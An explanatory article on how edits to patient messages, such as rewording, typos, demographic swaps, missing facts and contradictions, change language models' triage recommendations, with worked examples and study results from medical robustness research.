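# Altered medical prompts: how wording, demographic details, missing context and contradictions change language models' clinical recommendations

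## What it means to alter a medical prompt, and what the right response is

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give medical advice to the public and help clinicians answer their patients. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that advises people on how soon to see a clinician. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to assist with patient communication. A prompt is the text a user gives the model. Developers have tested medical models mostly on exam questions, which are tidy and complete, but patients' messages are often messy and incomplete. A tester can find out how much this matters by changing one thing in a message and comparing the model's advice before and after.

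### One message and four edits

Take an invented message from a patient:

> I'm a 52-year-old man. This morning I stood up under an open cupboard door and hit my head. I didn't pass out, I haven't been sick, and I feel fine now apart from a sore lump. The only medicine I take is warfarin. Do I need to see anyone?

He should go to an emergency department the same day. Warfarin slows clotting, and a small bleed inside the skull can go on growing while the patient still feels well. His message as it stands is the baseline (the same word covers the model's answer to it). The tester now writes four other versions, each with one change:

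- Reworded: "hi, 52 yr old guy, cracked my head on a cupboard door this morning. never blacked out, not been sick, feel fine now, just a sore lump. only medicine i take is warfarin. do i need to see anyone??"
- Sex swapped: "I'm a 52-year-old woman", and the rest as before.
- One fact removed: the sentence about warfarin is gone.
- One contradiction added: the message now ends "I'm not on any medication."

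Each change is a perturbation, or edit, that alters one thing in the prompt and leaves the rest alone. Rewording the message and swapping the patient's sex are content-preserving edits, because the right advice stays the same. Removing the warfarin sentence or contradicting it is a content-changing edit, and the right response may change too. A recommendation flips when it differs between the two versions of the prompt, for example if the model recommends hospital for the man and rest at home for the woman. After a content-preserving edit, a flip means that at least one of the answers is wrong, but after a content-changing edit, both may be right.

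Some flips are not caused by the edit. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same message can get different advice on two runs. The share of recommendations that change in this way is the resampling noise. In an early example, *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* (2024) ran 150 invented messages from kidney patients through ChatGPT twice. ChatGPT assigned the right urgency to 140 messages in each run, but its score on the 50 non-urgent messages fell from 49 to 46, and its score on the 50 emergencies rose from 46 to 49. At least six messages, or 4%, therefore got a different urgency level although their wording was the same. If the second run had used edited messages, a tester who ignored the noise would have attributed those six changes to the edit. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) accounted for this noise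 in *The Medium is the Message* by running their unedited messages repeatedly and comparing the effect of each edit with the change that re-running alone produced.

### How testers record the answer

Free-text advice is hard to compare, so testers sort it into a few fixed categories. Most of these categories concern triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Two formats are common.

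One is a set of three yes/no decisions, labelled MANAGE, VISIT and RESOURCE. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the model has to state whether the patient should self-manage at home, whether the patient should come into a clinic, urgent care or the emergency department, and whether the patient needs a medical resource such as a laboratory test, a scan or a specialist referral. For the man on warfarin, the right answers are no, yes and yes. The format is simple to score but coarse. VISIT covers both a clinic and an emergency department, so advice to book an appointment next month would produce the same three answers as advice to go to hospital now. The four models in MedPerturb (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med) almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended extra resources, so there is little room for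 an edit to lower the first rate or raise the second.

The other format is a scale of urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels, A to D. A means the patient can stay at home and monitor symptoms, B means an appointment some weeks away is soon enough, C means a doctor should examine the patient within 24 to 48 hours, and D means the patient should go to the emergency department now. An ordered scale lets a tester distinguish undertriage, which is recommending less urgent care than the case needs, from overtriage, which is recommending more. Undertriage is usually worse because it can delay life-saving treatment, while overtriage mainly uses up appointments and money.

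Both terms assume a reference answer, which is the recommendation the tester treats as correct. In the ChatGPT Health study, three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to set it for each vignette (a short written description of a patient's case). Thirty of the 60 vignettes had a single correct level, and the other 30 had two neighbouring levels that were both reasonable, as with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. In the latter cases, a model can switch between the two levels without giving bad advice either time.

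A model can also be consistent and wrong. One scenario in the same study was a worsening asthma attack that needed emergency department care. Ramaswamy and colleagues presented it in 32 versions, with and without test results, varying the patient's race and sex, remarks by friends or family, and obstacles such as lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of the 32. A tester who counted only flips would have found very few and might have called the system robust. Newer models also make such errors on unedited questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a comparison on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4.7% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. On high-risk questions, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. Reports of flips therefore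 need to include the baseline error rate.

### Fixing the right response in advance

Every test of this kind depends on the tester deciding the right response to each edit before running the model. Without that decision, a change in the model's recommendation cannot be scored, and a tester who decides after seeing the model's answer can too easily justify it.

The rule comes from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList framework for testing language software, describes two kinds of test that compare a pair of outputs. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter and expects the same output. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should matter and states beforehand how the output should change. Neither test needs a reference answer because, as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, CheckList checks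 how the original and perturbed outputs relate, not whether either is correct. This makes the tests easy to create, but it also means they would miss the asthma case.

Medical advice needs two further expected responses, because a good clinician who lacks a fact, or hears two incompatible ones, does not simply answer.

| Edit | Expected response | In the warfarin example |
|---|---|---|
| Content-preserving | The same answer | Reworded, or sex swapped: emergency department, as before |
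| Decisive fact altered | A changed answer, in a direction stated beforehand | "Warfarin" becomes "vitamin D": watch at home, with a list of warning signs |
| Decisive fact missing | A question back | No mention of medicines: ask whether he takes a blood thinner |
| Contradiction | The conflict pointed out | "I'm not on any medication": point out the mismatch, and play safe until he settles it |

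Published tests have sometimes gone wrong because an edit belonged in a different row of the table from the one its author intended. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy* (a different paper from the CheckList one), put a short demographic phrase in front of 150 exam questions and counted how often the answers changed. One question already began by describing its patient, so the edited version read "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". The phrase was meant to preserve the content but created a contradiction, and the right response to that is to point out the conflict. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, changed its answer for four of the six phrases tried on that question, and there is no way to tell how many of those changes were due to race or sex and how many to the garbled sentence. *Beyond Accuracy* acknowledges the problem and calls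 its method a stress test.

The same paper has an example of a decisive fact. A patient weighing 50 kg needs a first dose of heparin, a fast-acting blood thinner. The question gives the volume through which the drug spreads (60 mL per kg) and the target concentration (0.5 units per mL), so the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. If the weight is changed to 100 kg, the dose becomes 3,000 units. The expected response is exact, so a model that still answers 1,500 has missed the change.

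Few clinical facts are that clear-cut. Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to write such edits by making the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer right, and then to answer the new case. An automated judge rated only 228 of 900 attempts as successful. In 385 of the 672 failures, the model changed the case but repeated its old answer. Some of these changes were irrelevant. GPT-4o mini, for instance, turned a young man with inflamed bowels into a young woman, which has no bearing on the finding the question asked about. In other cases, the change may have made a different answer right and the model may have failed to respond to it. The count doesn't distinguish between the two. Someone other than the model being tested has to decide what the new answer should be, preferably a clinician, but no clinician reviewed these results.

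Exam questions supply the history and test results, but at a first visit the doctor has to ask for them, as *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out. A test can credit a model for asking only if the prompt allows it. If the model has to pick from fixed options, a lucky guess looks the same as a justified answer. The prompt in *The Medium is the Message* asked whether the information was sufficient and, if not, what else the model needed. MedPerturb accepted only yes or no. The ChatGPT Health study required one of the four levels and a short explanation, so a model that needed to know about blood thinners could at best have mentioned this in the explanation.

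The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as asking. The reply "Go to hospital if you take a blood thinner; otherwise watch for these signs" contains no question, but it deals with the missing fact safely, so it would be odd to mark it wrong.

### Two senses of "adversarial"

Researchers often call edited prompts "adversarial", but they use the word in two senses. In the narrower sense, a tester tries many edits and keeps the ones that make the model give a bad answer. In the looser sense, a tester adds ordinary communication errors (a typo, a vague description, a medicine the patient forgot to mention) to every case in the set, whether or not they make the model's answers worse.

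The distinction is clearest in work on image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines both quantities for a model $f$, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$. Adversarial robustness is the worst case:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change tailored to the model, and $b$ limits its size. Corruption robustness is an average:

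$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P(f(c(x))=y)\right]$$

Here $c$ is drawn from a set $C$ of common faults, such as blur or noise, chosen without regard to the model. An earlier version of the paper (2018) notes that "adversarial robustness" had already become interchangeable with "robustness" in general, and the confusion has carried over to medicine. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) separates the two by classifying edits as natural or adversarial.

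Searching for an edit that makes a model fail can show that the failure exists, and a dangerous failure deserves fixing however rare it is. But the search's success rate is a poor guide to how often patients would run into the failure, because they aren't looking for the most damaging wording. Applying ordinary errors systematically can show how often the advice would fail when patients make those errors. Suppose forgetting to mention a medicine worsens the advice in 10% of test cases, and 5% of real patients forget. If the test cases resemble real ones, about 0.5% of real messages would get worse advice for this reason. The test measures the 10%, but the 5% has to come from real messages, and few testers have that figure. Purkayastha and colleagues found that 20.3% of answers changed when they added a demographic phrase, but they warn that this figure measures sensitivity under stress, not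 how often such changes happen in practice. Likewise, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions in each message, a rate they tuned to be realistic yet noticeable, so their result applies to messages with about that many typos.

### Where the method comes from

The oldest precursor of altered-prompt tests is the matched-pair audit for discrimination. Investigators send two applicants, or two written applications, to the same employer or landlord and compare the replies. The two differ in race or sex but are alike in every respect that should count. Swapping demographic details in a medical prompt follows the same design, with a model in place of the employer. The second precursor is metamorphic testing, which programmers use when they cannot say what the correct output is but can say how two outputs should be related. CheckList brought this method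 to language software in 2020 with checks such as changing the place names in a review, which should not change whether a program judges the review favourable. The third precursor is the editing of medical exam questions. Alkaeed describes an example from 2024, MedFuzz, in which small changes misled models that had scored well on the original questions.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. The patient's story did not change, so a model that had worked out the answer from the clinical facts should have found its answer missing and picked the new option. All six models did worse on the altered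 questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each got 18 to 25 fewer right.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. That is plausible, but the edit also makes the questions harder, because choosing "none of the other answers" requires ruling out every alternative, while the original only requires recognising the right one. Doctors might also score lower on the edited questions, but the study has no human comparison. All six models have since had successors. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) reports scores between 95.6% and 97.2% for GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on unedited questions from the Japanese national medical exam. These scores do not settle whether the weakness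 has gone, because o3-mini also scored 96% on the original 68 questions and then 79% after the edit.

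## Choosing edits that match how patients and clinicians write

The four edits to the warfarin message illustrate the possible expected responses, but they are invented. Edits for a real test should copy what patients and clinicians actually write. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026), a framework for testing apps that advise people about their symptoms, has evaluators first state the use they want to examine, such as emergency care decisions, and the population they want to generalise to. Testers should settle the same two points before choosing edits. Testing a public chatbot requires messages from patients, while testing a program that summarises hospital records requires clinicians' notes. The tester then collects real examples of that writing, lists the kinds of errors and omissions in them, estimates how common and how dangerous each kind is, and chooses edits from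 the list.

### Where to find messages

Some tests of medical advice software use a fixed set of written cases. *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, for instance, took 45 vignettes from earlier work on symptom checkers and adapted them for ChatGPT. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, instead randomly sampled descriptions by real people who were asking whether and where to get care. *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* explains that they left the wording unaltered and matched the mix of symptoms to the mix that people bring to symptom checkers.

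Testers can use several kinds of text, and *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) lists public collections of most of them. Each has gaps that affect the choice of edits.

| Material | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Patients' own words in quantity (one collection, MedDialog, has 260,000 English conversations with doctors) | People who don't post in public, and any fact the writer left out |
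| Patient-portal messages | Questions from patients whose records a tester may be able to check | Patients who struggle to write online, and background the clinic already knows |
| Clinicians' notes | Shorthand and technical language | The patient's own wording, which the clinician has paraphrased |
| Synthetic records and dialogues | Known facts and few privacy problems | Errors that nobody told the generator to make |
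| Exam vignettes | A reference answer for every case | Nearly all the mess of real messages |
| Noisy-narrative benchmarks | Clean and messy versions of the same case | Often, a guarantee that both versions contain the same facts |

Mama and colleagues built a benchmark of noisy narratives. They had a language model describe sets of symptoms from an existing dataset plainly, with medium "noise" and with heavy noise, producing 3,600 triplets. They then trained three small language models to diagnose from the clean descriptions and tested them on the noisy ones. BERT's accuracy fell from 98.3% on clean text to 79.2% on heavy noise, ClinicalBERT's from 97.9% to 86.2%, and Flan-T5's from 97.1% to 87.1%. All three are far smaller and older than the models behind current chatbots, so these figures don't reliably indicate how ChatGPT would perform.

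The texts have a problem that would remain with any model. In the example that Mama and colleagues print, a patient with psoriasis complains of sensitive skin and dented nails. The heavy-noise version adds terrible itching, hives, the pollen season and a story about a cat. Some of these additions are new clinical facts that suggest an allergy, so a model that changed its diagnosis might be reasoning sensibly. Both noisy versions also sound like a forgetful old person who keeps losing track of what they were saying, although many patients write messy messages that don't sound like that.

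Dictation software tends to make errors that a spellchecker can't catch because the wrong word is a real one. For example, it can turn "hypertension" (high blood pressure) into "hypotension" (low blood pressure). Translation adds other errors. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports that the quality of translated patient materials varied substantially between languages and that professionals still had to check them. Testers whose users dictate or translate their messages should collect output from the tools those users rely on, instead of substituting typed English with added typos.

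### Sorting the errors

*Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* sorts misspellings in an online health community into typing slips ("docotor"), words spelled by ear ("byopsi", "methastasis") and deliberate colloquial spellings ("hooooooot flash"). Swapping letters at random imitates only the typing slips. Words spelled by ear are often medical terms, which a model most needs to recognise.

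*Texting Teens in Transition* counted errors in text messages between nurses and teenage patients and found only two spelling errors, probably because phones correct spelling. Typing errors turned up in 5 of the nurses' messages and 11 of the teenagers'. Of these errors, 25% were missing letters, 37.5% were repeated letters, and 37.5% were wrong words, some of which autocorrect had missed. The numbers are small, but wrong words are important to test because the reader may not notice them. "I'm not bleeding" and "I'm now bleeding" differ by one letter, and both are correct English. An edit that turns one into the other changes the content, but a program that counts altered characters would class it as a minor typo.

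Clinicians make different mistakes from patients. *Writing style of young physicians in the computer and internet era* examined notes and letters by Hebrew-speaking junior doctors and counted the mistakes in 20 of them. The doctors wrote English or Latin terms in Hebrew letters 52 times and invented abbreviations 20 times, but made 6 spelling mistakes. A test made of random typos would have missed most of these mistakes, though doctors elsewhere will have other habits. If a test prompt includes an invented abbreviation that another doctor at the same hospital couldn't work out, the expected response should be for the model to ask what it means.

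### What patients leave out

A real message shows a patient's errors but not what the patient left out, since nobody else knows what they could have mentioned. An experiment can reveal omissions by giving people the facts and recording which ones they pass on. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this with 1,298 adults in the UK in a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They collected the data between August and October 2024.

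Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person might consider. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

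| Who answered | Right level of care | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o playing a patient who consults a model | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People consulting a model | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

People who consulted a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the whole scenario, which suggests that users had not told them enough. Users then often failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model made, but editing the patient's message cannot reproduce that failure.

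Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times story. Several users mainly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one seems to have held facts back on purpose to check the model's suggestions against them later. All of these could become edits. With 16 cases out of 30, the true rate of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%, and it applies to ten chosen scenarios. People describing their own pain may also mention different things from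 people who have read about it.

Patient messages written by a model may be far more uniform than real ones. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use lay terms and keep its messages short. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, this simulated patient got the level of care either right in all ten conversations or wrong in all ten. Real people varied much more. The simulated scores for level of care only weakly predicted the human scores, and the scores for naming conditions were unrelated. Testers who plan to have a model write the edits should therefore compare its messages with real ones before relying on them.

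OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the model in the trial and that, according to its own data, current ChatGPT models are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. If that figure is right, newer models will recover some of the missing facts, and the models' scores in the trial are out of date. What people leave out of a first message depends less on the model, so the omissions are still a useful source of edits.

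### The two headache messages

Bean said in a story carried by CNA that "very, very small words make very big differences." In the trial's best-known result, two participants consulted GPT-4o about the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a life-threatening bleed around the brain). Both described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to a Reuters report (Newsmax, *Study*, 2026), one wrote of the "worst headache ever" and GPT-4o told that person to go to hospital. The other wrote of a "terrible" headache and was told to lie down in a darkened room.

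But these small words conveyed clinical facts. Doctors learn to treat "the worst headache of my life" as a warning sign of this kind of bleed. Only the person who got the right advice also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, as Bean and colleagues note beneath the transcripts, and that is an even stronger sign. One message therefore warranted more concern than the other, and some change in GPT-4o's advice was justified.

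GPT-4o had no good reason to tell anyone with these symptoms to lie down in the dark, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light may be meningitis and needs emergency assessment however it began. The two conversations show that GPT-4o could give dangerous advice on an incomplete message. They are weak evidence that wording alone changes the advice, because the facts also differed. Each conversation also took place only once, so resampling noise may have contributed.

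A proper test would send the model four messages about a headache, many times each. The messages would call the headache "worst ever" or "terrible", and either say it began suddenly or not mention its onset. Emergency care is the right answer to all four. The model depends too heavily on onset if it undertriages only when that detail is missing, and too heavily on the phrase "worst ever" if it undertriages whenever the message says "terrible" instead.

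### Writing for a machine

People also write differently when they expect a machine to read the message. In the preregistered study *Reduced symptom reporting quality during human-chatbot versus human-physician interactions*, Reis, Kunde and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to write simulated symptom reports for either a chatbot or a physician. The reports concerned unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms, according to the University of Würzburg's announcement. A language model rated how useful each report was for judging urgency, and physicians validated its scores.

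Participants wrote less useful reports for a supposed chatbot than for a supposed physician. The chatbot reports were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6, and this difference also appeared among participants who had symptoms at the time, according to DocCheck's *Vertrauen an der falschen Stelle*. The usefulness score was 8% lower for the chatbot, if *SherlockMS and the Case of the Half-Truth*, an informal column about the paper, is correct. Reis and colleagues suggest that people doubt whether a machine can understand the particulars of their case, and that some distrust its diagnoses or worry about privacy.

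A gap of 27 characters can matter, because a sentence such as "It came on within a minute." is that long. The researchers think a loss of this size could lead even a capable model to give wrong advice. That is possible, but the experiment measured the quality of the reports, not the advice that would follow from them.

Forum posts and portal messages that patients wrote for doctors are probably a little fuller than what a chatbot would receive, so cutting about a tenth of the text is a realistic edit for a test. Average length doesn't show which tenth to cut, so it makes sense to remove different facts in turn, starting with those a clinician would most want to know.

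### Sampling by frequency or by severity

The tester now has a list of errors and omissions and has to decide how many test messages to spend on each. To estimate everyday harm, the tester multiplies each error's frequency by its failure rate, as with the forgotten medicine earlier, and adds up the results. If $p_i$ is the share of real messages that contain error $i$, $h_i$ is the share of those in which it makes the advice worse, and errors rarely occur together, the total is roughly

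$$H = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

Suppose 40% of messages contain a misspelling, and the misspelling worsens the advice in 0.2% of those messages. Misspellings then worsen the advice in 0.08% of all messages. Suppose also that 0.5% of messages come from patients who forget to mention a blood thinner, and that this omission worsens the advice in 40% of those messages. The omission then worsens the advice in 0.2% of all messages, which is more than misspellings do, even though it is much rarer.

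In a random sample of 1,000 messages, only about five would lack the blood thinner. Even if the model handled all five well, its true failure rate on such messages could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To find dangerous failures, the tester has to sample by severity, writing many more test messages for the errors that could do the most harm. A clinician can rank these errors before any model runs by asking what would happen if the reader took the message at face value. A missing fact that would change the advice from staying home to going to the emergency department would rank far above a misspelling with only one plausible reading.

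One set of tests can serve both aims. The tester writes, say, 200 messages for each serious error, measures $h_i$ for each error, and then weights the results by $p_i$ to reflect everyday proportions.

### Naming an edit after a group of patients

Researchers often name the group that an edit is meant to represent. In the nine edits that Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues used, for example, extra spaces represent patients with little technical skill, and hedging ("I think", "maybe") represents patients with health anxiety. The test only shows how the model responds to spaces and hedges. Naming a group is appealing because it makes a changed recommendation look like evidence of unfairness to vulnerable people.

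Linking an edit to a group, such as patients with low technical skill, takes separate evidence. Researchers need to collect messages from patients whose technical skill or anxiety has been measured independently, show that the feature is more common in the group than among comparable patients, and confirm the difference in messages that weren't used to find it. *The Next Frontier in Communication and the ECLIPPSE Study* (Schillinger, McNamara and colleagues, 2017) describes a roughly similar project on health literacy, which aimed to build and validate a profile of linguistic complexity from the portal messages that patients and clinicians exchange.

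Even if one group of patients does use a phrasing more often, testing that phrasing may reveal less about the group than the test's label implies. Suppose 10% of patients have health anxiety, and 40% of them hedge, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 4% of all messages are hedged messages from anxious patients and 18% are hedged messages from other patients, so more than four in five hedged messages come from patients without health anxiety. If hedging worsens the advice 5% of the time, it does so for 2% of anxious patients and 1% of the rest. That gap may well deserve attention, but it is much smaller than a test that adds a hedge to every "anxious" patient's message would suggest.

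Without such evidence, the label rests on a stereotype. Extra spaces can come from a phone keyboard or pasted text, and an anxious patient may write with great certainty that something is wrong. The label can also hide harm to people outside the group, such as a calm patient who hedges out of politeness. It is safer to name the edit after the change in the text, such as "two hedging phrases added", and not to mention patient groups until someone has measured how they write.

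### A specification for one edit

A written specification lets another tester repeat the edit and dispute the choices behind it. The example below takes one comparison from the headache messages and uses an invented baseline: "I'm 20 and since last night I've had a terrible headache that came on suddenly. My neck is stiff and light hurts my eyes. What should I do?"

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Edit | Remove "that came on suddenly" |
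| Source | The subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario in the Oxford trial, where one participant mentioned the sudden onset and another did not |
| Frequency | To be counted: the share of first messages on this scenario that don't mention the onset |
| Part changed | The timing of the main symptom. The severity, the other symptoms, the age and the question stay the same |
| Size of change | 4 of 28 words |
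| Expected response | Emergency care now, as for the baseline. A question about the onset is welcome but must not replace this advice |
| Counts as a failure | Any less urgent advice, or a question with no advice to seek emergency care |
| Reason for including it | Severity: a patient who stays at home with this condition may die |

The edit changes the prompt's content but not the expected response, because the remaining symptoms are enough to justify emergency care. Physicians should confirm that before anyone runs the test. The missing frequency is not hard to find, because Bean and colleagues have published their transcripts. With 600 responses for each of three models, spread over ten scenarios, about 180 conversations should cover this scenario.

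## Changing wording, tone and typing

Edits to a message's wording, tone or typing should preserve its content. This is harder than it sounds, and some editing methods do it better than others.

### How to make each edit

The examples below are edited versions of two sentences from the warfarin message: "I feel fine now apart from a sore lump. The only medicine I take is warfarin." Gourabathina and colleagues used the first seven procedures in *The Medium is the Message*, where they call hedging "uncertain" language and emphatic language "colorful".

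| Edit | How to make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | By rule: insert or replace letters at 3% of positions | "I feel fine nopw apart from a sorw lump." |
| Extra spaces | By rule: insert one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions | "I feel fine now ap art from a sore lump." |
| Lower case | By rule | "the only medicine i take is warfarin." |
| Upper case | By rule | "THE ONLY MEDICINE I TAKE IS WARFARIN." |
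| Exclamation marks | By rule: replace the full stop after each statement | "The only medicine I take is warfarin!" |
| Hedging | By a language model, told to add words such as "maybe" and "suppose" | "I suppose I feel fine now apart from a sore lump." |
| Emphatic language | By a language model, told to add words such as "wow" and "really" | "Wow, I really feel fine now apart from a sore lump!" |
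| Paraphrase | By a language model or a person | "I'm all right now, though the bump is tender." |
| Lay for technical terms | By a person, or by a model with a clinician checking | "The only medicine I take is a blood thinner." |
| Brand for generic drug names | By rule, from a list of pairs that a clinician has checked | "The only medicine I take is Coumadin." |

Another tester can exactly reproduce edits made by a rule, but a rule applies regardless of meaning. Lower-casing, for example, turns "AIDS" into "aids". Rules can also produce text that looks unlike anything a person would type, such as "pastV feWw days" in one published example.

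Hedges and emphasis have to fit the sentence, so a rule can't add them. Gourabathina and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to add them, as they did for the tone edits in MedPerturb. In their example, a cancer patient asks whether a new rash is a side effect of treatment. The hedged version begins "I think I've developed a rash", which makes the rash less certain. In the emphatic version, the patient asks whether the rash is "really a side effect", as if someone had already said it was. Both edits slightly change the content. In the warfarin message, "a really sore lump" would describe a worse injury, and "the only medicine I take is warfarin, I think" would be a reason to ask what else the man takes.

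Replacing medical terms automatically can cause worse errors. Alkaeed used software that replaces a term with the candidate closest in meaning, as measured by a numerical similarity score. It correctly turns "fever" into "pyrexia", but it also turns "auscultation" (listening to the body) into "stethoscope". One rewording that Alkaeed lists as harmless moves the word "immediately" from starting insulin to recommending it, so starting insulin is no longer described as urgent. Replacing technical terms with lay ones can lose detail, because lay terms are often broader. Knowing that the man with the head injury takes "a blood thinner" is enough to send him to hospital, but not to answer a question about which foods to avoid, because the answer depends on the drug.

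In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a rule to swap brand and generic drug names, but the swaps needed several rounds of checking. They began with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US database of drug names. Some brand names were ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", and others belonged to veterinary products or to combinations of several drugs. In some questions, the rule replaced the name of a drug the patient was receiving intravenously with the name of a skin preparation. The final list had 525 brand-generic pairs, and two physicians still had to remove questions in which the swap made no sense.

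### Nine edits and four models

*The Medium is the Message*, presented in June 2025, is the fullest test of such edits. Gourabathina and colleagues took 100 questions from cancer patients, with record summaries written by GPT-4, and 175 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They removed cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically, such as ovarian and prostate cancer, which left 61 cancer cases and 147 forum cases. They edited each case in nine ways: the seven described above, swapping the patient's gender, and removing all signs of gender.

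GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med answered every version three times. The temperature, a setting that controls how much the wording varies between runs, was 0.7. Llama-3-8B then extracted the MANAGE, VISIT and RESOURCE decisions from the models' free-text replies.

Each figure below is the number of percentage points an edit added to the resampling noise, averaged across the four models and both sets of cases.

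| Edit | Self-management advice changed, either way | Newly told to self-manage | Wrongly told to self-manage | No longer told to see a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic language | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 | 3.77 |
| Hedging | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 | 2.36 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 4.07 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.15 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 1.90 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.05 | 3.61 |
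| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| Lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 | 3.85 |
| Upper case | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 | 2.80 |

All of these increases are statistically significant except the 0.96 for typos. The paper also reports an average for each column, but it is not the simple mean of the rows (the first column's is 7.31, while the mean of its rows is 7.72), so it is safer to quote the individual rows.

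The 7–9% range in the first column covers changes in either direction, including advice to stop self-managing and get care. Medical Economics incorrectly reported that altered messages made the models 7–9% more likely to recommend self-management. The increase in patients newly told to self-manage was smaller, between about 1 and 6.5 points.

If both columns are shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions imply, subtracting the second from the first gives a rough idea of how many of the extra changes led to more care. For emphatic language, the extra changes split almost evenly, with 6.5 points towards less care and 6.4 towards more. For hedging, 6.8 points were towards more care and 3.0 towards less. For lower case, nearly all the extra changes were towards less care. Gourabathina and colleagues note that overall accuracy did not change, which could happen if new errors in one direction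 replaced old errors in the other.

The edits shifted advice about visits more clearly towards less care. Extra spaces, for instance, raised the rate of withdrawn visits by 3.95 points but raised the rate of all changes to visit advice by only 0.94 points, so the models must have added visits less often than they did when re-run on the unedited message. The same pattern holds for seven of the nine edits. This is probably the most worrying result in the paper, because some of these patients needed to see a clinician.

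The figures for wrong advice come from few cases. Clinicians' answers were available for 80% of the oncology cases and 60% of the forum cases, about 137 in all, so 5.9 points is about eight cases in a single run. Gourabathina and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with using a language model to write edits and label answers. They checked the model's edits and labels by hand and plan to use human edits and labels in future.

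### Why the edits have such similar effects

Eight of the nine edits raised the rate of changed self-management advice by 5.4 to 9.8 points, with overlapping margins of error. This similarity is surprising because the edits differ greatly in size. In the message about the rash, the exclamation edit changes one character, while the upper-case edit changes nearly every letter. If the effect depended on how much of the text changed, these two edits should have produced very different results.

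Many cases may be borderline between two recommendations, so that almost any change to the prompt would alter the recommendation in some of them. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results in roughly this way, as general brittleness rather than a specific effect of each edit.

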